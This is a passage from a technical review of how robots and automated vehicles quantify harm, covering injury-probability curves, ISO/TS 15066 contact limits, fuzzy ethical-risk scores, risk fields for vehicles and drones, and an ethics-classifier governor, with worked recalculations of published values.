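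Records also under-represent minor crashes, because there is usually no police report when a cyclist falls, gets up and rides home. A curve fitted to the reported crashes will therefore tend to overstate the risk at low speeds. Police officers also grade injuries at the roadside, and less finely than a hospital would. *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019) fits its curves for cyclists and pedestrians to police grades with three levels: slight, serious and fatal.

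The model is an *ordered probit*, which adds a fixed amount to a normal score for each unit of collision speed. If the speeds are in km/h, the fitted amount for cyclists is 0.032 per km/h. A cyclist with a 10% risk of serious injury would then have a risk of about 17% if the car were going 10 km/h faster, and about 37% if it were going 30 km/h faster.

More detailed databases help with the grading but contain fewer crashes. *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025) uses GIDAS, a German database of investigated accidents, and selects crashes in which the front of a car hit the side of another car or a bicycle. The curve for cyclists is higher and steeper than the one for car occupants, in line with Geisslinger's finding. One of the three impact zones had too few crashes for the regression to converge, so the analysts merged it with another. They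 also take the narrow uncertainty band around their curves as evidence of a good fit. A narrow band shows that the data determine the curve's two parameters precisely, but the true relationship could still have a different shape.

### Contact limits for robot arms

A robot arm that works beside people without a fence will sometimes touch them, and most contacts are far too gentle to appear in any injury database. The standard method for arms therefore sets a limit instead of estimating an injury probability. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in 2016, lists the highest force and pressure that an arm may exert on each part of the body. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporated the specification's requirements.

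The force limits apply to a whole body region, while the pressure limits apply to particular points within it. These are some of the 2016 values for contact in which the arm presses or traps the person:

| Body region | Force limit | Pressure limit at one point |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 110 N/cm² (jaw muscle) |
| Chest | 140 N | 120 N/cm² (breastbone) |
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 200 N/cm² (back of the dominant hand) |
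| Thigh and knee | 220 N | 250 N/cm² (thigh muscle) |

For a brief knock from which the person can recoil, the limits double, except on the face, skull and forehead.

The pressure limits come from an experiment at the University of Mainz. The researchers pressed on 29 points of the body in 100 healthy adults and recorded the pressure at which each person began to feel pain. The limit for each point is the 75th percentile of the recorded values, so about three quarters of the volunteers began to feel pain at or below that pressure. The force limits come from a literature review and are meant to keep the contact below a grade 1 injury, such as a bruise.

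A planner can convert a force limit into a speed limit. The specification treats the body part as a spring. All the kinetic energy of the impact goes into compressing it, which gives the highest permissible relative speed:

$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \mu = \left(\frac{1}{m_H}+\frac{1}{m_R}\right)^{-1}$$

*F*<sub>max</sub> is the force limit, *k* is the stiffness of the body part, and *m<sub>H</sub>* and *m<sub>R</sub>* are the effective masses of the body part and the moving robot. For the chest, the specification gives a stiffness of 25 N/mm and an effective mass of 40 kg. If the robot's effective mass is 10 kg, *μ* is 8 kg and the doubled force limit of 280 N allows a speed of about 0.63 m/s. A hand is three times as stiff, but its effective mass is only 0.6 kg, so it moves away when struck and the same robot may approach it at 1.36 m/s.

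A planner can use these limits to rule out motions, but not to judge how much worse one permitted motion is than another. A force of 70 N on the chest is half the limit, but the Mainz experiment provides no evidence that it does half the harm, and no probability that it causes injury. To compute an expected harm, the planner would need a curve of injury against force, fitted to data from people who had been hurt. The volunteers were also healthy adults, so the pressure limits may be too high for a child or for someone with thin skin.

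### Scoring harms that are not injuries

*Towards Ethical Risk Assessment of Symbiotic AI Systems with Fuzzy Rules* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2024) introduces a method for assessing ethical risk when data are lacking. Its example is a care robot that brings a patient medicine she refuses. If the robot accepts the refusal, her health may suffer. If it keeps insisting, it may override a decision that is hers to make, and she may stop trusting it. The paper's list of ethical risks includes physical and mental harm and violations of autonomy, privacy, trust and fairness.

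The method is *fuzzy logic*, which Lotfi Zadeh developed in the 1960s. It lets a patient's condition be severe to a degree between 0 and 1, rather than either severe or not, as in ordinary logic. A *membership function* gives the degree for each input value. The degree measures how well the word "severe" fits a known condition, not the probability that the condition is severe.

Dyoub and Lisi's system takes two inputs, each from 0 to 10. A doctor rates the severity of the patient's condition, and the robot rates the patient's mental state from conversation, movement and facial expressions. The system divides each scale into five overlapping sets, and hand-written rules connect these sets to a level of risk. For a severity of 3.5 and a mental state of 2, the system returns a risk of 35%, between low and medium.

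This version scores only physical harm, although autonomy is half of the dilemma. Oddly, when severity is high, the rules also assign a very high risk to an average mental state, only a high risk to a bad one, and a very high risk again to a very bad one. A patient whose mood sinks from average to bad would therefore appear to be in less danger.

### One fuzzy score, step by step

*ff4ERA* (2025) extends the system to three risks: physical harm, violation of autonomy and loss of trust. Each gets its own score, which is a product of three numbers:

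$$\text{score} = \text{risk level}\times\text{certainty}\times\text{weight}$$

In the case study, the patient's readings on a scale from 1 to 10 are 8 for severity, 6 for mental state, 7 for blood pressure and 9 for body temperature. The membership functions are triangular. The function for "high" severity is 0 up to a reading of 5 and then rises linearly to 1 at 10, so a reading of 8 is high to degree 0.6. Blood pressure is high to degree 0.25 and temperature to degree 0.75.

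One rule makes physical harm high if severity, blood pressure *or* temperature is high. The system takes the largest degree for "or", which is 0.75 here. A second rule makes physical harm medium if severity *and* the mental-state rating are both medium, and the system takes the smallest degree for "and". A third rule makes physical harm low if severity is low and the mental-state rating is high.

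The outputs "low", "medium" and "high" are also triangles, drawn over a scale from 0 to 100. The system cuts off each triangle at a height equal to the degree to which its rule applies, then merges what remains into one shape. The risk level is the horizontal position of that shape's centre of gravity. The published value for physical harm is 78.

The certainty factor expresses how much experts trust the evidence and the rule. The strongest piece of evidence, the temperature, has a degree of belief of 0.79, and the rule has a confidence of 0.8. Multiplying the two gives 0.632.

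To set the weights, an expert compares the risks in pairs and judges whether one is moderately, strongly or extremely more important than the other. Each term stands for a range of numbers. "Moderately" is 2 to 4, centred on 3, and "strongly" is 4 to 6. In the case study, physical harm is rated moderately more important than autonomy and strongly more important than trust, and autonomy is rated moderately more important than trust. The method takes the geometric mean of each risk's comparisons and rescales the results to add up to 1. Physical harm gets a weight of 0.573, so its score is 78 × 0.632 × 0.573 = 28.25. Autonomy scores 4.57 and trust 4.95.

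Several of the published intermediate values don't follow from the published definitions. The membership table rates a severity of 8 as medium to degree 0.15, but the triangle for "medium" ends at 7, so the degree should be 0. The geometric means also contain errors. Recalculating from the definitions gives a higher score:

| Quantity | Published | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Risk level for physical harm | 78 | 82.5 |
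| Weight of physical harm | 0.573 | 0.637 |
| Certainty | 0.632 | 0.632 |
| Score | 28.25 | 33.2 |

The method checks whether the expert's comparisons agree with each other. If physical harm matters three times as much as autonomy, and autonomy three times as much as trust, then physical harm should matter nine times as much as trust, but the expert put it at five. A consistency ratio below 0.10 is acceptable. *ff4ERA* reports a ratio of 0.69, concludes that the judgments may need revision, and uses the weights anyway. The reported ratio is also an arithmetical error, and the correct value is about 0.03. The expert was hypothetical, assumed for simplicity, so the comparisons don't reflect the views of anyone who works with patients.

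Physical harm ranks first by a wide margin regardless. The way the formula uses certainty is a deeper problem. Because it multiplies by certainty, a robot with poor evidence of danger gives the patient a low risk score, and a robot with no confidence in its rule gives her a score of zero. The ethical governor for robot manipulation described earlier instead adds a term for uncertainty, so doubt raises the score. The formula in *ff4ERA* has another problem with autonomy. The certainty factor of 0.648 belongs to the conclusion that the risk to autonomy is *low*, so the more certain the robot is that it is hardly violating her autonomy, the higher the autonomy score.

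### Testing the score

*ff4ERA* tests its scores by sensitivity analysis, which varies the inputs and observes how the output changes. It proposes that a sound model should be monotonic, meaning that raising a risk factor should raise the score.

Three of the four inputs for physical harm pass the monotonicity test or barely affect the score, but severity fails it. As severity rises from low to high with the other readings fixed, the score first dips and then climbs. The patient's temperature is high throughout, so the merged shape always includes the "high" triangle, cut off at 0.75. When severity reaches the medium range, the "medium" triangle joins it and pulls the centre of gravity down. A recalculation gives a risk level of 68.5 at a severity of 5 and 82.5 at a severity of 8. A lower score for the lower severity is reasonable, but the published curve also shows a lower score at 5 than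 at 2, even though the patient's condition is worse. *ff4ERA* calls this an expected consequence of overlapping triangles and suggests ways to reshape them, yet it still lists monotonicity among the properties that the tests confirm.

The rules for autonomy have a similar fault, which the tests don't cover. The patient's competence rating is 4, which counts as mostly medium. One rule covers medium competence with medium insistence by the robot, but no rule covers medium competence with high insistence. The risk level for autonomy is about 35 when the robot's insistence is 5 but drops to about 19 when it is 7 or more, so the robot can lower the risk level by pressing the patient harder.

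A second test adds random noise to the expert's comparisons 500 times, and physical harm keeps the largest weight. A third test, a Sobol analysis, varies all the inputs at once to measure how much of the variation in the score each one causes. In the text, the weight for physical harm ranks first, causing 26.5% of the variation by itself. But in the accompanying table, that weight causes 16.1%, and the certainty factor ranks first with 25.5%. In both sets of figures, expert opinions affect the score more than any single reading from the patient.

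These tests check whether the formula behaves as its designers intended. No patients took part, so the tests can't show whether patients with higher scores come to more harm.

The score is also hard to use for choosing an action. None of the four inputs for physical harm depends on what the robot does next, so the score is the same whether the robot insists, gives up or calls a caregiver. It indicates that the patient is in danger, but the rules don't specify how much insisting would reduce that danger, which the robot would need to know to decide whether to insist.

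### Comparing fuzzy scores with injury probabilities

A designer might want one robot to weigh both kinds of harm, using a logistic curve for falls and collisions and a fuzzy score for autonomy. Both methods produce numbers that can be written as percentages, but the robot could add or compare them only if several conditions were met.

Each number would have to refer to an event that either happens or doesn't. A harm of 0.31 refers to serious injuries, which a hospital can count, but an autonomy level of 25 doesn't refer to any event. The designers could choose one, such as the patient later saying that the robot overrode her decision. They could then record how often this happens and adjust the membership functions until a level of 25 meant 25 such complaints in 100 refusals.

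A score of zero would have to mean no risk, but the triangles in *ff4ERA* can't produce a zero. The centre of gravity of the "low" triangle is never below 16.7, and that of the "high" triangle is never above 83.3. A robot that left the patient's decision entirely alone would still get an autonomy level of at least 16.7. A planner that added this level to an injury probability would be counting harm to the patient's autonomy where there was none.

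The score for one risk would also have to stay the same when the designers add another, as the probability of an injury does. But the weights add up to 1, so adding a risk lowers the weights of the others. If the expert added privacy and rated it as important as physical harm, the weight of physical harm would fall from 0.637 to 0.391 and its score from 33 to 20, even though the patient's condition hadn't changed.

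Finally, the designers would need to put the two harms on one scale. They could ask patients what chance of a serious (MAIS3+) injury they would accept to avoid being overruled about their medicine. If the typical answer were 1 in 1,000, being overruled would have a severity of 0.001 on a scale where a MAIS3+ injury is 1. Patients would give different answers, and some would refuse to compare the two. But the figure would at least come from the people who bear both risks, and a robot could multiply it by the measured frequency of complaints and compare the result with the chance of a fall.

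## What is a risk field, and when do its values mean something?

A risk field assigns a value to every point in the space around a robot, whereas an injury probability describes one possible collision and a fuzzy score describes one patient. The idea comes from obstacle avoidance, where the values only had to keep a robot arm from hitting things. Designers of automated vehicles later added speed, mass and a penalty for each kind of object, and called the result risk. The values in most of their fields don't correspond to events that someone could count, but those in maps of the danger that drones pose to people on the ground do.

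### Repelling obstacles and an attracting goal

Khatib (1986), in *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots*, treated the robot as an object moving through a field of forces, where the goal attracts it and obstacles repel it. The field can be pictured as a landscape in which the robot moves downhill toward the goal at the bottom of a bowl. The method needs so little computation that Khatib ran it in real time on an industrial arm, with a camera tracking moving obstacles.

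The repulsive part, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives it, is:

$$U_{\text{rep}}=\begin{cases}\tfrac12 k\left(\dfrac1\rho-\dfrac1{\rho_0}\right)^2 & \text{if } \rho\le\rho_0\\[4pt] 0 & \text{if } \rho>\rho_0\end{cases}$$

Here *ρ* is the distance to the obstacle, *ρ*<sub>0</sub> is the distance at which the repulsion starts, and *k* sets its strength. With *k* = 1 and *ρ*<sub>0</sub> = 1 m, the value is 0.5 at half a metre from the obstacle, 4.5 at a quarter of a metre, and goes to infinity at the surface. The force on the robot is the steepness of the field, *k*(1/*ρ* − 1/*ρ*<sub>0</sub>)/*ρ*², which is 4 at half a metre.

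Suppose the robot is half a metre from a long wall, and the goal is 4 m straight ahead, behind the wall. If the attraction equals the distance to the goal in metres, the goal pulls the robot forwards with a force of 4, and the wall pushes it back with a force of 4. If the robot drifts sideways, the goal pulls it back into line, so it stays stuck. It has reached a *local minimum*, a low point in the landscape that isn't the goal. Khatib acknowledged that this can happen in cluttered surroundings and suggested that a higher-level planner supply intermediate goals.

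The settings strongly affect the robot's behaviour. *Comparative Analysis of Control Barrier Functions and Artificial Potential Fields* (2020) reports a simulation in which only *ρ*<sub>0</sub> changed. The robot reached its goal at values of 1 and 0.25, got stuck at 0.5, and began to oscillate at 0.1. *Distance Field Driven Reinforcement Learning for Reactive and Robust Collision Avoidance* (2026) still uses the formula, but adds a small sideways force to help the robot get round obstacles.

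Khatib chose the formula because it gives smooth, stable motion and an impassable barrier. We therefore cannot infer anything about injury from a value of 4.5, which is the same whether the obstacle is a wall or a child.

### The driving safety field

In 2015, Wang, Wu and Li described a *driving safety field* that was meant to measure both the possibility of an accident and its severity. It has three parts. Stationary objects and lane markings produce a potential field, moving objects produce a kinetic field, and drivers produce a behaviour field, which is stronger for drivers with poor skills or a record of violations. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Driving safety field theory modeling and its application in pre-collision warning system*, supplied specific formulas. Each object has a "virtual mass" *M*, which determines the strength *E* of its field:

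$$M = m\,T\left(1.566\times10^{-14}\,v^{6.687}+0.3345\right), \qquad E=\frac{K R M k_3}{(k_3-v\cos\theta)\,r^{k_1}}$$

The virtual mass is the object's physical mass *m*, multiplied by a factor *T* for its type and by a function of its speed *v* in km/h. In the second formula, *r* is the distance from the object, *R* describes road conditions such as visibility and grip, and *K*, *k*<sub>1</sub> and *k*<sub>3</sub> are constants. The angle *θ* is measured from the object's direction of travel. Wang and colleagues borrowed this directional term from the Doppler effect, which raises the pitch of an approaching siren. If *k*<sub>3</sub> is 45, as they set it, and speed is in m/s here, the field of a car moving at 15 m/s is twice as strong in front of the car as at the same distance behind it.

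They fitted the speed function to Chinese accident statistics for 2013, using one data point for each of five classes of road:

| Road class | Average speed | Deaths per accident | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 100 km/h | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| First class | 70 km/h | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Second class | 50 km/h | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Third class | 35 km/h | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Fourth class | 30 km/h | 0.31 | 0.33 |

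This is the only part of the field whose unit anyone could check, and the evidence for it is weak. Nearly all the rise comes from the highways, which differ from village roads in more than speed. The average speed on a road also differs from the speed at which vehicles collide. According to the fitted curve, a car at 50 km/h is only 1% more dangerous than a parked one.

The field could give people more weight than objects through the type factor *T*. Wang and colleagues explain that hitting a pedestrian is a greater loss than hitting an animal, but they give no value of *T* for either. Without such values, physical mass largely determines how much weight each road user gets. A 1,400 kg car at 50 km/h has a virtual mass of 473, while a 70 kg pedestrian walking at 5 km/h has a virtual mass of 23. The pedestrian would need a *T* of about 20 to repel the ego vehicle as strongly as the car does.

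Wang and colleagues calculate a potential energy for each hazard and add up these energies instead of forces, because forces have direction and can cancel out. A vehicle between two equal hazards is in more danger than it would be beside one, but the forces from the two sides sum to zero. The final index combines the total energy with its rate of change and divides the result by the value for a standard dangerous situation, in which a car follows another at a gap of one second and would hit it in four seconds.

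In a test of the index, 24 drivers each followed a car on a straight road in Beijing while the car's speed varied between 25 and 65 km/h. In some runs, the driver of a third car in the next lane cut in or pretended to. In these runs, the index averaged 0.575 in the second before the following driver braked and 0.268 in the second after. The usual measure, the inverse of the time to collision, also fell after braking. But it was negative in 5.5% of the readings taken just before braking, because the car in front was pulling away. Unlike the field, it did not include the third car.

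The experiment shows that the index tends to be high when drivers decide to brake. No crashes occurred, so the experiment provides no evidence about how often harm follows a given value. Wang and colleagues set the warning thresholds at the 50th and 90th percentiles of their data, so half of the readings count as "dangerous" or worse no matter how safe the driving was.

They acknowledge that they did not calibrate the other parameters. In the experiment, they set *T* to 1 for every vehicle and assumed the same risk factor for every driver. They also set *k*<sub>1</sub> to 1, although their model requires a value above 1. The formula for the potential energy divides by *k*<sub>1</sub> − 1, so it has no finite value with the published settings.

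### The driver's risk field

Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020), in *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model*, attach the field to the ego vehicle instead of the obstacles. Their *driver's risk field* represents the driver's belief about where the car might be in the next few seconds, given that people see and steer imprecisely. A separate map assigns a cost to each object in the scene. The model multiplies the two at every point of a grid and adds up the products:

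$$C=\sum_{x,y}\text{cost}(x,y)\;a\,e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}, \qquad a=p\,(s-v\,t)^2, \qquad \sigma=(m+k_i|\delta|)\,s+c$$

For each grid point, *s* is the distance along the car's predicted path and *d* is the distance sideways from it. The field is highest at the car and falls to zero at the distance the car will cover in the look-ahead time *t* of 3.5 seconds. Its width *σ* grows with *s* and with the steering angle *δ*. The constant *k<sub>i</sub>* differs between the inside and outside of a bend, which makes the model cut corners as people do.

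With the fitted value of *p*, 0.0064, and a speed of 10 m/s, the height *a* is 2.56 at a point 15 m ahead. Another car there has a cost of 2,500, so a single grid point on the path adds 6,400 to the perceived risk. A point a metre to the side of the path adds only about 970. The model uses a threshold instead of minimising the total. It brings the car towards a preferred speed and intervenes only when the total exceeds the threshold, first by steering and then, if that isn't enough, by slowing down.

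Kolekar and colleagues fitted the model to data from a 25-year-old man who drove a simulated track ten times normally and ten times with instructions to go faster. They searched for the parameters that best reproduced his steering, speed and position in the lane. They assumed a cost of 0 for the lane and 500 for the area outside it, and found the cost of 2,500 for a car through the search. The threshold was 3,000 for normal driving. For the faster runs, they raised the threshold to 5,200 and increased the preferred speed and acceleration, but kept the field and the object costs the same.

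They then compared the model's behaviour with published studies of seven situations, including curves, narrow lanes and oncoming traffic. The studies ranged from observations of 8,400 cars on 35 American curves to a steering game with 12 players, according to the supplement by Kolekar and colleagues. The model mostly reproduced the trends, such as slower driving on tighter curves. However, it doesn't return fully to its lane after overtaking, and it would speed up at a junction because it counts a larger area as free road.

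Perceived risk here is a belief multiplied by a consequence, like an expected harm, but the belief is not a probability because it can exceed 1. Its height at the car is 7.84 at 10 m/s and 31.36 at 20 m/s. The costs that represent consequences have no unit. If every cost and the threshold were ten times larger, and the gain that converts excess risk into braking were ten times smaller, the model would drive exactly as before. The total risk also depends on the grid spacing, since halving it puts about four times as many points on each object.

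The costs are also supposed to reflect the danger an object poses. As an illustration, Kolekar and colleagues suggest 4,000 for a car in traffic and 8,000 for a roadside tree, which makes sense for a driver worried about their own safety. By the same reasoning, a pedestrian would get a low cost, because hitting one would put the driver in little danger. The experiments included only cars as obstacles, so the model has no fitted value for a person.

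### Fields with separate terms for people

Later work has tried to fill this gap. *Reachable Sets-based Trajectory Planning Combining Reinforcement Learning and iLQR* (2025) lists limited consideration of vulnerable road users among the weaknesses of risk fields. Two planners from 2026 treat these road users separately. *RiskWorld* (2026) computes one layer of motion risk for vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists. It normalises the layers before passing them to a neural network, so equal values in the two layers need not represent equal danger.

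*MC-Risk* (2026) gives each vulnerable road user a hill with its own formula:

$$\text{VRF}=\frac{H}{\left(\dfrac{d_\parallel}{\gamma+k_{pl}|v_\parallel|}\right)^2+\left(\dfrac{d_\perp}{\delta+k_{pw}|v_\perp|}\right)^2+1}$$

The distances *d*<sub>∥</sub> and *d*<sub>⊥</sub> are measured along and across the person's direction of travel, and *γ* and *δ* set the hill's length and width. To make the shape more realistic, the hill stretches as the person moves faster, and a further term shifts it forwards because people usually keep moving in the same direction. The designer sets the height *H*, a scaling constant that determines how much the person counts relative to everything else in the field.

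A risk value can have a physical unit without measuring a physical quantity. *REACT* (2025) multiplies its lane term by the kinetic energy ½*mv*², which is 75,000 joules for a 1,500 kg car at 10 m/s, and then by several weights and the squared distance from the lane centre. The result may be in joules, but it isn't an energy that an instrument could measure at the edge of a lane or that a crash would release.

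*Probabilistic field approach for motorway driving risk assessment* (Mullakkal Babu, Wang and colleagues) comes closer to a measurable quantity by defining the field over the vehicle's predicted positions. A designer can give such a field a checkable unit only if the collision probability is a true probability and the severity refers to a real outcome.

### Ground-risk maps for drones

A ground-risk map has both. It divides the land under a drone's possible routes into cells and gives each cell the number of casualties to expect if the drone flies over it. In its simplest form, counting only deaths, the value of a cell is:

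$$\text{deaths per flight hour}=\lambda\times\rho\times A\times q$$

Here *λ* is the number of crashes per flight hour, *ρ* is the number of people per square metre, *A* is the area the falling drone sweeps, and *q* is the probability that a person it hits will die. The following numbers are invented. The drone crashes once in 10,000 hours, 2,000 people per square kilometre (0.002 per square metre) are outdoors, the drone sweeps 5 m², and 30% of those hit die:

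$$0.0001\times0.002\times5\times0.3=3\times10^{-7}$$

If the cell is 100 m across and the drone flies at 10 m/s, a crossing takes ten seconds and carries a risk of about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths. The calculation assumes that the drone comes down in the cell where it fails. A more detailed map would spread the impact over neighbouring cells to allow for gliding and wind.

If a fleet flies ten million hours over cells like this one, the operator should see about 1,000 crashes, 10 people hit and 3 deaths. If there are 5,000 crashes, the failure rate was wrong, and the operator would find this out long before there were enough deaths to show it. The population figure can also be wrong, for example when a festival fills an empty park, but someone can check it by counting the people there.

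Because the values are expected deaths, their ratios are meaningful too. Flying over a cell with four times as many people outdoors adds four times as many expected deaths, so a detour around it lowers the total only if it crosses fewer than four of the emptier cells.

### Changing the path by rescaling the field

The values of a tuned field have no such meaning, but its scale can still determine what the robot does. Suppose the delivery robot from the first example uses the *MC-Risk* formula for a stationary pedestrian, with *δ* set to 1 m. It can pass her at a distance of 1 m, where the field is *H*/2, or at 2 m, where it is *H*/5. The wider pass takes two seconds longer. For each pass, the planner adds the delay in seconds to the field's value at the closest point, then picks the pass with the lower total.

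| Height *H* | Total for 1 m pass | Total for 2 m pass | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 m |
| 10 | 5 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 m |

Doubling *H* makes the robot pass farther from the pedestrian, although the pedestrian is no more likely to be hit and would be no worse hurt. The designers might prefer this wider pass, and they could adjust *H* until the robot moved as they wanted. But they couldn't cite the field as evidence that the wider pass is worth two seconds, because they chose *H* to produce that result.

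Rescaling a risk field can change the path even if the planner considers only risk. *DRIFT* (2026) defines its field as a non-negative potential whose higher values mark regions that a vehicle should avoid or treat with caution. This definition determines which points are worse, but not by how much. Suppose one route crosses a single point with a value of 3, and another crosses two points with a value of 2 each. A planner that adds up the values takes the first route, because its total is 3 and the other's is 4. If the designers square the field, every point keeps its rank and the definition still holds, but the totals become 9 and 8, so the planner takes the second route. Squaring a ground-risk map would be a mistake, because its values are expected deaths, and two cells with 2 expected deaths each have 4 in total.

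A road vehicle could also use a field with checkable units. For each position on a grid, its planner could calculate the expected severity used by Tolksdorf and colleagues, with a separate layer for each road user. If severity were the probability of a serious injury, each value would be an expected number of serious injuries. Doubling the values for pedestrians would then predict twice as many serious injuries among them, and injury records could disprove that prediction. The designers would still have to decide how many seconds of delay a given reduction in injuries is worth.

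## Can a model trained on moral judgments supply the score?

The designers of a risk field decide how much a pedestrian counts by setting the height of the hill that represents her. With a classifier trained on moral judgments, the people who labelled the training examples make that decision instead. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* describes the robot-arm governor mentioned earlier, which uses such a classifier to judge descriptions of tasks. The number it gives the robot to act on is a rescaled probability that people would condemn a sentence, and the classifier missed a third of the condemned sentences in its test.

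### The judgments behind the classifier

The governor's classifier is DistilBERT, a small language model, further trained on a data set called ETHICS. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS to measure how well language models predict widely shared moral judgments. The governor uses the commonsense part, about 21,000 scenarios in which a narrator describes something they did. Each scenario has a label for whether the narrator clearly should not have done it.

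Paid online workers wrote the short scenarios in pairs, one clearly wrong and one not clearly wrong. Other workers relabelled them, and Hendrycks and colleagues discarded those with low agreement. The longer scenarios come from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the person posting was in the wrong. A post needed at least 100 votes and 95% agreement to be included. The labels come from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain. Annotators in India matched these labels 93.9% of the time.

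The governor treats "clearly wrong" as "unsafe", but an action can be one without being the other. Keeping extra change given by mistake is wrong but injures nobody. Few people would condemn a cook for carrying hot oil through a busy kitchen, though it is dangerous. The scenarios also describe human conduct, such as breaking into a building, so they differ from a robot arm's task descriptions ("pass the scissors to the patient"). *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (2025) reports that the developers of Delphi, an earlier model that judges everyday situations, also used ETHICS, merging it with three similar collections.

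### The formula depends on one probability

If *p* is the probability that the classifier gives to "unsafe", the governor's score is:

$$R = 0.6\,p + 0.2\,\bigl(1-\max(p,\,1-p)\bigr) + 0.2\,\mathrm{Var}(p,\,1-p)$$

The arm carries out the task if *R* is below a threshold and otherwise moves to a safe pose. The middle term is meant to measure the classifier's uncertainty, and the last term measures how far apart the two probabilities are. The governor's designers set the three weights empirically.

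Since there are only two labels, the probability of "safe" is always 1 − *p*, so the whole score depends on *p*. The variance of the two probabilities is 2(*p* − ½)² if the software computes a sample variance, and half of that if it computes a population variance. The paper doesn't specify which, but it reports scores up to about 0.67, and the population version can't exceed 0.65. With the sample variance, the formula simplifies to:

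$$R=\begin{cases}0.1+0.4p+0.4p^2 & \text{if } p\le\tfrac12\\[2pt] 0.3+0.4p^2 & \text{if } p\ge\tfrac12\end{cases}$$

Both expressions rise with *p*, and they meet at a score of 0.4, so the score ranks tasks in the same order as *p*. A threshold on the score is therefore equivalent to a threshold on *p*. A score of 0.4 corresponds to a probability of 50%, and a score of 0.5 to a probability of 71%. A designer who sets the threshold at 0.5, thinking that this means "more likely unsafe than not", will let through tasks that the classifier gives a 70% probability of being unsafe.

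| Probability of "unsafe" | 0.6 × probability | Uncertainty term | Variance term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 10% | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.064 | 0.144 |
| 25% | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.225 |
| 50% | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.400 |
| 75% | 0.450 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.525 |
| 90% | 0.540 | 0.020 | 0.064 | 0.624 |
| 100% | 0.600 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.700 |

The table also shows that the two extra terms together add between 0.075 and 0.1 to every score. Their sum varies little because the uncertainty term is largest when *p* is near 0.5, while the variance term is largest when *p* is near 0 or 1. The uncertainty term alone would make the governor more cautious about doubtful tasks, but the variance term removes almost all of this effect. With three or more labels, the extra terms could change the ranking, because *p* would no longer determine the other probabilities.

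### Why the scores have two peaks

The paper reports that the scores cluster between 0.10 and 0.15 and between 0.65 and 0.70, and suggests that the governor separates routine tasks from those that are close to people or critical for safety. But a fully confident classifier can only produce scores of 0.10 and 0.70. The lower cluster covers probabilities up to about 11%, and the upper one covers those of about 94% or more.

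A classifier that chose between 1% and 99% by coin toss for each sentence would produce scores of 0.104 and 0.692. Its histogram would have the same two peaks, although it had learned nothing about the tasks. The peaks are therefore evidence that the classifier is confident, but only weak evidence that it separates kinds of task. Comparing scores for tasks that people had already sorted into routine and dangerous would give better evidence. For the simulated arm, the paper reports that descriptions of potential physical harm consistently got high scores, but it gives no counts.

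### What the classifier got wrong

The paper does give counts for the classifier's verdicts:

| Label in the data | Classifier's verdict: acceptable | Classifier's verdict: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 1,173 | 324 |
| Unsafe | 419 | 866 |

The classifier was right 73% of the time. It missed 33% of the unsafe cases and raised a false alarm in 22% of the acceptable ones. Of the cases it passed as acceptable, 26% were labeled unsafe. A conservative filter would have more false alarms than misses, so these results don't fit the paper's description of the governor as a conservative safety filter.

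These cases were almost certainly sentences from ETHICS, not robot events. The table adds up to 2,782, exactly a fifth of the 13,910 commonsense scenarios in the ETHICS development set, and the governor's developers set aside a fifth of their data for validation. A miss here means the classifier disagreed with the label on a sentence, so the counts don't measure how often an arm under the governor's control would hurt someone.

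The result is modest even as a test on sentences. Hendrycks and colleagues trained BERT-base, a larger relative of DistilBERT, on the same kind of data and got 86.5% accuracy on their ordinary test set. On a harder set, filtered to reduce superficial cues, accuracy fell to 48.7%, slightly worse than guessing. Much of the accuracy on the ordinary set may therefore come from cues that a robot's task descriptions wouldn't contain.

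### How a rising loss reveals overconfidence

During training, developers track the *loss*, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. A probability of 90% gives a loss of 0.11, 10% gives 2.3, and 0.1% gives 6.9. A classifier that always answered 50% would have an average loss of 0.69.

The governor's loss on its training sentences fell from about 0.62 to below 0.05, but its loss on the validation sentences rose from about 0.55 to nearly 1.75. By the end, its probabilities for the validation sentences were much worse than a constant 50%. If the table above comes from the same stage of training, the classifier still got most verdicts right, so the high loss must come mainly from very confident wrong verdicts. If the correct verdicts added no loss, the wrong ones had an average loss of 6.6, which corresponds to a probability of about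 0.1% for the correct label.

The paper identifies the rise as overfitting and recommends remedies such as regularisation and more varied data, but it also describes the behaviour as consistent with a conservative filter. Overconfidence is particularly bad for a filter. If the classifier gives a dangerous task a 0.1% probability of being unsafe, the task scores 0.10, the same as a harmless one, and no practical threshold would catch it.

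The reported scores range from 0.12 to 0.67, which corresponds to probabilities from about 5% to 96%. A classifier that stayed within this range and got 73% of its verdicts right would have a loss of at most about 1.35. The scores and the higher final loss therefore can't come from the same version of the classifier on the same sentences, and it is unclear which version would control the arm.

### What the probability refers to

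If the developers fixed the overconfidence, so that the classifier was well calibrated on ETHICS, a value of 0.3 would be the probability that people had labelled a sentence as clearly wrong. Of all the sentences with this value, 30% would have that label.

The ETHICS dataset leaves out most scenarios that divide people, so a classifier trained on it learns to predict a near-unanimous verdict. Its score is the probability of that verdict, not the share of people who would object to the action. A score of 50% means the classifier is uncertain which way the verdict would go. Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether a model's uncertainty could at least identify controversial cases, using about 1,000 scenarios on which forum users had split. Given one controversial scenario and one clear-cut one, BERT-large was less certain about the controversial one only 58% of the time. The best model they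 tested reached 69%, and guessing would give 50%.

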